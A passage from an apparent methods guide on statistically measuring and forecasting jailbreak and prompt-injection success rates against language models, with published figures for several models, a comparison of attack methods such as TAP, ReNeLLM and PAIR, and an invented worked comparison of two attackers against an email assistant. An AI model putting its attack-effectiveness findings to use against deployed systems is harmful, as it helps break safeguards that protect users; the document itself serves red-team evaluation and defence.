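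The starting point can also be unreliable on a well-defended target. On the model with the 15% rate, only about 0.2% of individual attempts succeeded. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues repeated the test with another random seed on different hardware, ASR@100 was 8%.

### Claude Opus 4.5 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a chart of how often prompt injections and similar attacks succeeded against five models. Willison (2025) transcribed the figures in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. These models are no longer current, but the figures are a good test of the arithmetic.

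If every behaviour had the same 4.7% chance of success per attempt and attempts were independent, ASR would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The first figure is a little too high and the second is far too high.

A Beta model does better at ten attempts. With a = 1, the formula reduces to ASR@K = K/(b + K), and a one-attempt rate of 4.7% gives b = 20.3. The forecast is then 33% after ten attempts and 83% after 100. The same calculation for all five models, using only each one's one-attempt rate, gives:

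| Target | 1 attempt, measured (%) | 10 attempts, measured (%) | 10 attempts, Beta forecast (%) | 100 attempts, measured (%) | 100 attempts, Beta forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5 | 60.7 | 59 | 92.0 | 93 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 59 | 87.8 | 94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3 | 51.1 | 48 | 85.6 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3 | 41.9 | 44 | 72.4 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 33.6 | 33 | 63.0 | 83 |

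Every forecast is within four points of the measurement at ten attempts but too high at 100, where the error is largest for the two most robust models. A tester who stopped at ten attempts would have had good reason to trust the forecasts, but would have overestimated Opus 4.5's ASR@100 by 20 points.

No other choice of a and b fixes this, because a Beta curve that matches Opus 4.5 at one and 100 attempts has an a of about 0.37 and gives 28% at ten, almost six points too low. A cruder model fits all three figures. If 63% of the behaviours have a 7.5% chance of success per attempt and the rest have none, the success rates at one, ten and 100 attempts are 4.7%, 34% and 63%.

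Many other mixtures would fit the three numbers equally well, so the fit doesn't show that the cruder two-group model is right. That model predicts that ASR will stay at 63% after 1,000 attempts, while the Beta curve with a = 0.37 predicts 84%. Counting successes per behaviour would help distinguish the models. Each breakable behaviour should break about seven or eight times in 100 attempts under the two-group model, whereas under the Beta model some should break dozens of times and others once or twice. A developer that publishes an attempt curve could add these counts with almost no extra work.

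The definition of an attempt also limits the forecast. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes the figures to a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. In the model's system card (the document in which a developer reports its tests), Anthropic says the benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART), tests agents that use tools. Its attacks come from a public arena where thousands of expert red-teamers refined them, and Gray Swan chose a subset that had worked on several models. In each attempt, the attacker therefore uses existing material and writes nothing new for Opus 4.5.

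The full collection, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), has 4,700 attacks for 44 behaviours, or about 107 per behaviour. If Gray Swan's subset has no more attacks per behaviour, 100 attempts would use up nearly all of them. A forecast for 1,000 attempts would then assume that somebody writes 900 more attacks of the same quality. With 44 behaviours, the 95% margin of error around 63% would be about 14 points, too small to explain the Beta model's 20-point miss.

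For coding environments, Anthropic used a different attacker, Gray Swan's Shade, which adapts its attacks to the target and had up to 200 attempts to refine them. Its success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 0.3% with one attempt to 10.0% with 200 when the model used extended thinking (a longer stretch of reasoning before it acts), and from 0.7% to 17.5% when it didn't. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, the rates would have reached 45% and 75%. Shade could learn from its failures, but its actual rates were still far lower, probably because most of the scenarios were very hard for it and a few were much easier.

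### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

SABER predicts what more attempts at each behaviour would achieve. A developer may instead want to know whether any of the next 100,000 prompts will cause one specific behaviour, such as the model giving instructions for making a dangerous substance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem.

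A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the behaviour. A prompt that fails once may have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand or one in a million, and recording only the failure loses that difference. Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the method uses only those.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in a test set of, say, 1,000.
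2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts, such as the top one in 100,000.

Suppose the tenth-highest probability among 1,000 prompts is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. Going from the top one in 100 to the top one in 1,000 has shrunk the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. A straight line in these scores means that every further tenfold step shrinks it by a third again, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should therefore work about 0.2% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. (The real fit uses all ten scores.)

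Jones and colleagues tried this with prompts about 19 chemical and biological substances, on models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. They forecast results for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, including test sets of only 100 prompts, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

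A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can still be useful because elicitation probabilities vary so much. It would distinguish a worst prompt that works once in ten tries from one that works once in 10,000. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for a developer deciding whether to release a model. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

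In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues read the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model, which takes a single pass and no sampling. Outsiders testing a closed model often can't do this. Sampling many answers per prompt also worked in a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. That experiment took at least 100 answers for each of 10,000 prompts.

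One experiment tested whether forecasts could help a tester choose between two attackers. With a fixed amount of compute, the tester could have Claude 3.5 Haiku write many prompts or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which uses more compute per prompt, write fewer. The goal was to find the single most effective prompt. Forecasts from a small sample of each model's prompts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. They can therefore catch a large mistake in allocating compute but don't help much when the options are close.

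The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, and the experiments on misuse covered only adversaries that don't adapt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their prompts to the model. The ten highest scores also depend on which prompts are in the test set, so the forecast is worth repeating on several random subsets to see how much it varies.

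### The rising cost of each new find

Fuzzing researchers have measured, on a much larger scale, how the number of bugs found grows with effort. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two fuzzers, AFL and libFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four years of processor time. Doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs. But each additional bug takes exponentially more effort, so finding new bugs at a steady rate requires an exponentially growing number of machines.

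A simple case shows how both results can hold. Suppose one bug turns up once in 100 inputs, another once in 1,000, another once in 10,000, and so on. Doubling the machines halves the expected wait for each bug. But finding one more bug in a fixed time takes about ten times as many machines, so doubling them adds only about 0.3 of a bug.

Attackers that sample repeatedly from a fixed source of prompts should show the same pattern, and the Opus 4.5 figures do. ASR rose by 29 points between one attempt and ten, and by another 29 points between ten and 100, so the second gain took ten times as many additional attempts. This trend can't continue for long, because two more tenfold increases would take ASR past 100%. The pattern implies that a safety team that triples its test budget will usually find less than it hopes. An outsider with three times the team's budget gains equally little, but may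 need only one success.

The law is less informative about attackers that learn, because Böhme and Falk's result concerns the same fuzzer running on more machines. When an attacker learns, one discovery can make the next few easier to find for a while. The measures also differ, since a bug count can keep growing as long as the program has bugs, while ASR reaches its maximum once the attacker has succeeded on every listed behaviour. A fuzzing team can also meet exponentially growing compute needs for some time by using thousands of machines, but an attacker on a commercial model meets rate limits and account suspensions much earlier.

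### When the attacker changes

Everything so far assumes the attacker stays the same. A measured success rate is evidence of what that attacker can do, and extrapolating that rate to more attempts doesn't put an upper limit on what a new method could achieve.

In tests by He and colleagues against gpt-oss-120b, TAP broke 22.5% of the HarmBench behaviours within 100 target calls, while ReNeLLM broke 97.0% using 7.1 calls on average. Both methods used the same judge and attacker model. A tester who had run only TAP could have fitted a curve to its results and correctly forecast a modest rise over the next 900 calls, but that forecast would not have shown that another published method could already break nearly every behaviour.

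Anthropic's results show how quickly a low attack success rate can stop being reassuring. In tests where the model operates a computer through its screen, Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, even with 200 attempts and no extra safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the model had saturated the benchmark and said it would develop stronger adaptive attacks. The next model's card, from February 2026, also reports success rates by number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Opus 4.6 with extended thinking in a computer-use environment succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts, or 57.1% within 200 with safeguards. In a coding environment, none of the attacks worked.

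The newer model may have been less robust, the attacks may have been stronger, or both. We can't tell which from the percentages alone, so comparing the cards would require running the old attacks on the new model and the new attacks on the old one.

These tests are also small, even though their results are reported to a tenth of a percent. The 200-attempt results for computer use, including 28.6%, 57.1%, 78.6% and 92.9%, are all multiples of one-fourteenth, so there were probably 14 scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's attack success rate was 85.7% without extra safeguards and 92.9% with them. If there were 14 scenarios, that apparent harm from adding safeguards is a difference of one scenario. Even with no successes in 14 scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the share this attacker could break would be about 19%.

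In the same card, Anthropic cites research by Nasr and colleagues on adaptive attacks and warns that a model can do well against known attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones.

Panfilov and colleagues found that the success of existing attacks rose steadily with the capability of the model running them, so a team can estimate how often a current attack would succeed with a more capable future model. The estimate is rough because the trend is an average over many pairs of models, and it doesn't cover new attack methods.

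### What a team can still claim about a target

Successes support stronger claims than failures do. A confirmed success proves that this version of the target has a weakness, and a better attacker wouldn't change that. If attacker A broke 30% of the behaviours and people have checked the verdicts, the best possible attacker can break at least 30% with the same access and budget. Failures show only that the tested attackers did not get through.

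A claim about robustness is therefore justified only if it includes its conditions. A team might write that three named attackers, with 100 attempts per behaviour each, together broke 12 of 200 behaviours on a given version of the model with its usual safeguards on. It could add a forecast for the same attackers at 1,000 attempts, provided that their attempts are independent and the forecasting model passed a check on the earlier part of the data. It could also say that a new version resists these attackers better than the old one did. It couldn't conclude that "the model is 94% secure", because the next attacker may have nothing in common with these three.

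Adding a different kind of attacker usually strengthens the claim more than adding attempts does. One can check this roughly in the data from He and colleagues by leaving out one attacker and seeing how well the others would have prepared a team for it. On gpt-oss-120b, ReNeLLM broke 97.0% of the behaviours. The best of the other six language-model attackers, PAIR, broke 30.5%, so a team relying on those six would have badly underestimated the target's vulnerability. CodeAttack, which only fills in eight fixed templates, broke 83.5%. Including it would have taken eight calls per behaviour and brought the team's estimate much closer to ReNeLLM's result.

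## A comparison of two attackers worked through with numbers

The comparison in this section is invented, except for results credited to named papers. It follows one experiment from planning to conclusion because the corrections described so far can cancel or reinforce one another, which is hard to see when each is considered separately.

### The plan

A safety team wants to choose between attackers A and B for testing its email assistant. The team freezes one version of the target, picks 100 behaviours and allows 50 target calls per behaviour. Each attacker makes ten complete runs and uses all 50 calls on each behaviour, even after a recorded success, so the experiment uses 2 × 10 × 100 × 50 = 100,000 target calls.

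Before the first run, the team writes down its question: within 50 calls, does A break a larger share of behaviours like these than B does, as a person would judge it? It also writes down how it will read the 95% interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 percentage points, the team will conclude that the difference is too small to matter. Otherwise, if the whole interval lies on one side of zero, it will conclude that one attacker is stronger. Any other result will leave the question open.

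A pilot gave an estimated standard deviation of 6 points between runs. With that spread, ten runs of each attacker on a fixed list of behaviours give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 points, but only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference of 5.

The plan also has to specify how to count attacks that crash. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), 229 of 3,240 runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 produced no usable plan, and the failure rate differed between some of the conditions being compared. Dropping those runs could have biased the result, so the paper reports it three ways: with the failed runs excluded, with all of them counted as failed attacks, and with all of them counted as successful attacks. The team adopts the same rule, though no attacks crash in this example.

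### The raw result

Over ten runs each, A's average ASR@50 is 62% and B's is 54%, both with a standard deviation of 6 points between runs. The standard error of the difference is 6 × √(2/10), or 2.7 points. With that many runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.10, so the interval for the difference is 8 ± 5.6 points, or 2.4 to 13.6. The p-value is about 0.008.

That interval covers only the 100 listed behaviours, but the team asked about behaviours like these in general. For each behaviour, the team therefore subtracts B's success rate over its ten runs from A's. The 100 differences average 8 points, with a standard deviation of 35 points. The standard error of that average is 35/√100, or 3.5 points, which widens the interval to about 1 to 15 points.

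The team should not simply add the two margins together, because the spread between items already includes the random variation in each item's score, as Miller shows. It does not include luck that affects a whole run, such as an early find that helps with many later behaviours. If the 100 searches in a run were independent, the standard deviation between runs would be at most about 5 points at these success rates. The 6 points here may therefore include some shared luck, although ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Adding all the run-to-run variance would count some of it twice and give an interval of about −1 to 17.

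A bootstrap that resamples runs and behaviours together removes the need to guess. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) uses one for attacks found with PAIR. A's lead is borderline, so the team would need this calculation if it planned to stop here.

### What the audit changes

The judge records 620 successes for A and 540 for B, counting each behaviour at most once per run. Human auditors check a random 100 successes from each attacker without knowing which attacker produced them. They read the responses that the judge flagged for each success and confirm it if at least one response is a real success. They confirm 70 of A's and 84 of B's.

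The corrected rates are 0.62 × 0.70 = 43.4% for A and 0.54 × 0.84 = 45.4% for B, so A now trails by 2 points instead of leading by 8.

The new interval has to include the uncertainty of the audit. The two precision figures have standard errors of 4.6 and 3.7 points. Multiplied by the raw success rates, they contribute 2.8 and 2.0 points. The choice of behaviours contributes about 2.7 points, which is the earlier 3.5 multiplied by the average precision of 0.77. Together they give

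√(2.7² + 2.8² + 2.0²) ≈ 4.4 points,

and an interval of −2 ± 8.6.

| Stage | A | B | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, these 100 behaviours | 62% | 54% | +8 | 2.4 to 13.6 |
| Raw, behaviours like these | 62% | 54% | +8 | 1 to 15 |
| After the audit | 43.4% | 45.4% | −2 | −11 to 7 |

Under the team's rule, the experiment has not shown either attacker to be stronger. It has not shown them to be equally strong either, since B could be 11 points better or A 7 points better. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), which evaluates AI agents for penetration testing, also warns that a non-significant result from few runs may only reflect low statistical power. The audit did show that the judge's precision was 14 points lower on A's successes, with an interval of 2.5 to 25.5, so the raw comparison favoured A.

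Fiedler found a similar false lead in real data. On a set of maths questions, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B were only 0.3 points apart. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma behind by 4.6 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Correcting the verdicts with separate human labels for each model cut the gap to 0.9 points, with an interval that included zero. Multiplying by precision also reordered the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

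### Why the order matters

The team settled the question, the budget and the list of behaviours first, because no later calculation can correct a mismatch in them. It calculated the final interval last, using all the sources of error together. Moving the raw interval of 1 to 15 down by 10 points would have given −9 to 5, which is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the audit.

Two shortcuts in the audit would have misled the team. If it had pooled the labels and applied the average precision of 77% to both attackers, A would have kept its lead, by 47.7% to 41.6%. If it had audited only A, because A was ahead in the raw results, B would have led by 54% to 43.4%, a gap of more than 10 points instead of 2. The team should commit to the audit before it sees the raw rates. Otherwise, it may check the verdicts only when it dislikes the result.

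### Where the calculation simplifies

The corrected rates assume that the judge missed no real successes, and the evidence for this is mixed. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), people audited the judges' verdicts on attacks against agents, and every error they found was a false success. But in the human-labelled sample from *ATTCK-R*, 18 of the 160 conversations (11%) that the judge had passed as harmless were real violations.

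If the judge missed successes in 11% of the recorded failures in this example too, A would gain 4.3 points and B would gain 5.2, because B has more recorded failures. B's lead would grow only from 2 points to 3. Unequal miss rates matter more. If the judge missed successes in 11% of A's recorded failures and none of B's, A would lead by 2 points, and in the opposite case B would lead by 7. Checking this takes a long time, because each recorded failure consists of 50 unflagged responses. Auditing just 20 failures per attacker would mean reading 2,000 responses, which would take about 67 hours at two minutes each.

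The calculation also treats the judge's errors as independent. If the same errors recurred across runs, so that each set of 100 audited successes gave only as much information as 60 independent ones, the final interval would widen to about −12 to 8.

The behaviours may also be related. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversational attacks on agents that use tools, groups similar scenarios into 17 families, and its bootstrap resamples whole families. Suppose the team's 100 behaviours formed 20 families of five, with an intra-class correlation of 0.3 in the differences between A and B. The raw interval would be about −3 to 19, so A's lead would have been inconclusive even before the audit.

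Auditing whole behaviours works here because the attackers used all 50 calls. If they had stopped at the first recorded success, a false success would have ended the attack and left the remaining calls unused. This would have happened on 18.6% of A's attacks and 8.6% of B's. If each attacker could have broken a third of those behaviours with the unused calls, A would have finished about 1 point ahead of B instead of 2 behind.

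### Which extra data would help most

The team can estimate the value of more data from the same variances. These are the margins of error it could expect if the rates stayed the same:

| Change to the experiment | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| None | ±8.6 points |
| 20 runs per attacker instead of 10 | ±8.3 at best |
| 200 behaviours instead of 100 | ±7.7 |
| 200 audited successes per attacker instead of 100 | ±7.1 |
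| 400 audited successes per attacker | ±6.3 |
| 200 behaviours and 400 audited successes per attacker | ±5.0 |

More runs help least because they reduce only the noise within each behaviour. In Miller's example with 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, an unlimited number of answers would lower it only to 6.6.

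The extra audits are also much cheaper. *SIR* (2026), which attacks agents that operate a computer, puts the cost of running 50 test cases at $25 to $250, depending on the target. If each target call cost as much as one of those cases, the team's 100,000 calls would cost $50,000 to $500,000, and doubling either the runs or the behaviours would add the same amount again. Auditing another 100 successes per attacker would take about 20 hours in total, at six minutes each.

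Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot audit to decide where to spend the remaining human labels. A pilot would gain almost nothing here, because even the best split of 200 labels, about 118 for A and 82 for B, narrows the margin by less than 0.1 points.

If the difference stayed at −2, none of the changes in the table would settle the comparison. To conclude that the attackers are within 5 points of each other, the team would need a margin of error of about 3 points, which would take roughly 600 behaviours and 1,100 audited successes per attacker. The team may reasonably decide that the answer isn't worth that much work and choose the cheaper attacker, as long as it doesn't present the choice as a finding about the attackers' strength.

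### What to report

Basic details are often missing from published comparisons. Of the 150 fuzzing papers reviewed in *SoK*, 38 did not say how many processor cores they used, and 21 did not state the number of runs. For someone else to repeat the analysis above, the team's report would need to include:

- **The question and the decision rule**, with the date on which the team fixed them and any other comparisons it ran.
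- **The target and the attackers:** exact versions, settings and safeguards, the model behind each attacker, its starting prompts, and any tuning, including which behaviours the tuning used.
- **The behaviours**, how the team chose them and which ones are related.
- **The budget:** the cap on target calls, the stopping rule, and the attacker calls and tokens used. Nguyen and colleagues also ask for the number of parallel searches and for results from unmodified requests with the same response budget.
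- **Every complete run**, with its random seed, its success rate and the number of crashed attacks.
- **The judge:** its version, instructions and threshold, and whether it also guided either attacker.
- **The audit:** how the team drew the sample, what it told the labellers, and the number of successes checked and confirmed for each attacker.
- **The interval:** how the team calculated it and which sources of randomness it covers. Fiedler's checklist asks for this because two intervals with the same label may cover different things.
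- **The log**, in enough detail for the later corrections that Chouldechova and colleagues say coarse records often rule out. Here, a table of 2,000 rows, one per behaviour per run, plus the 200 human labels would be enough to recalculate every interval in the example. It doesn't have to contain a working attack prompt.
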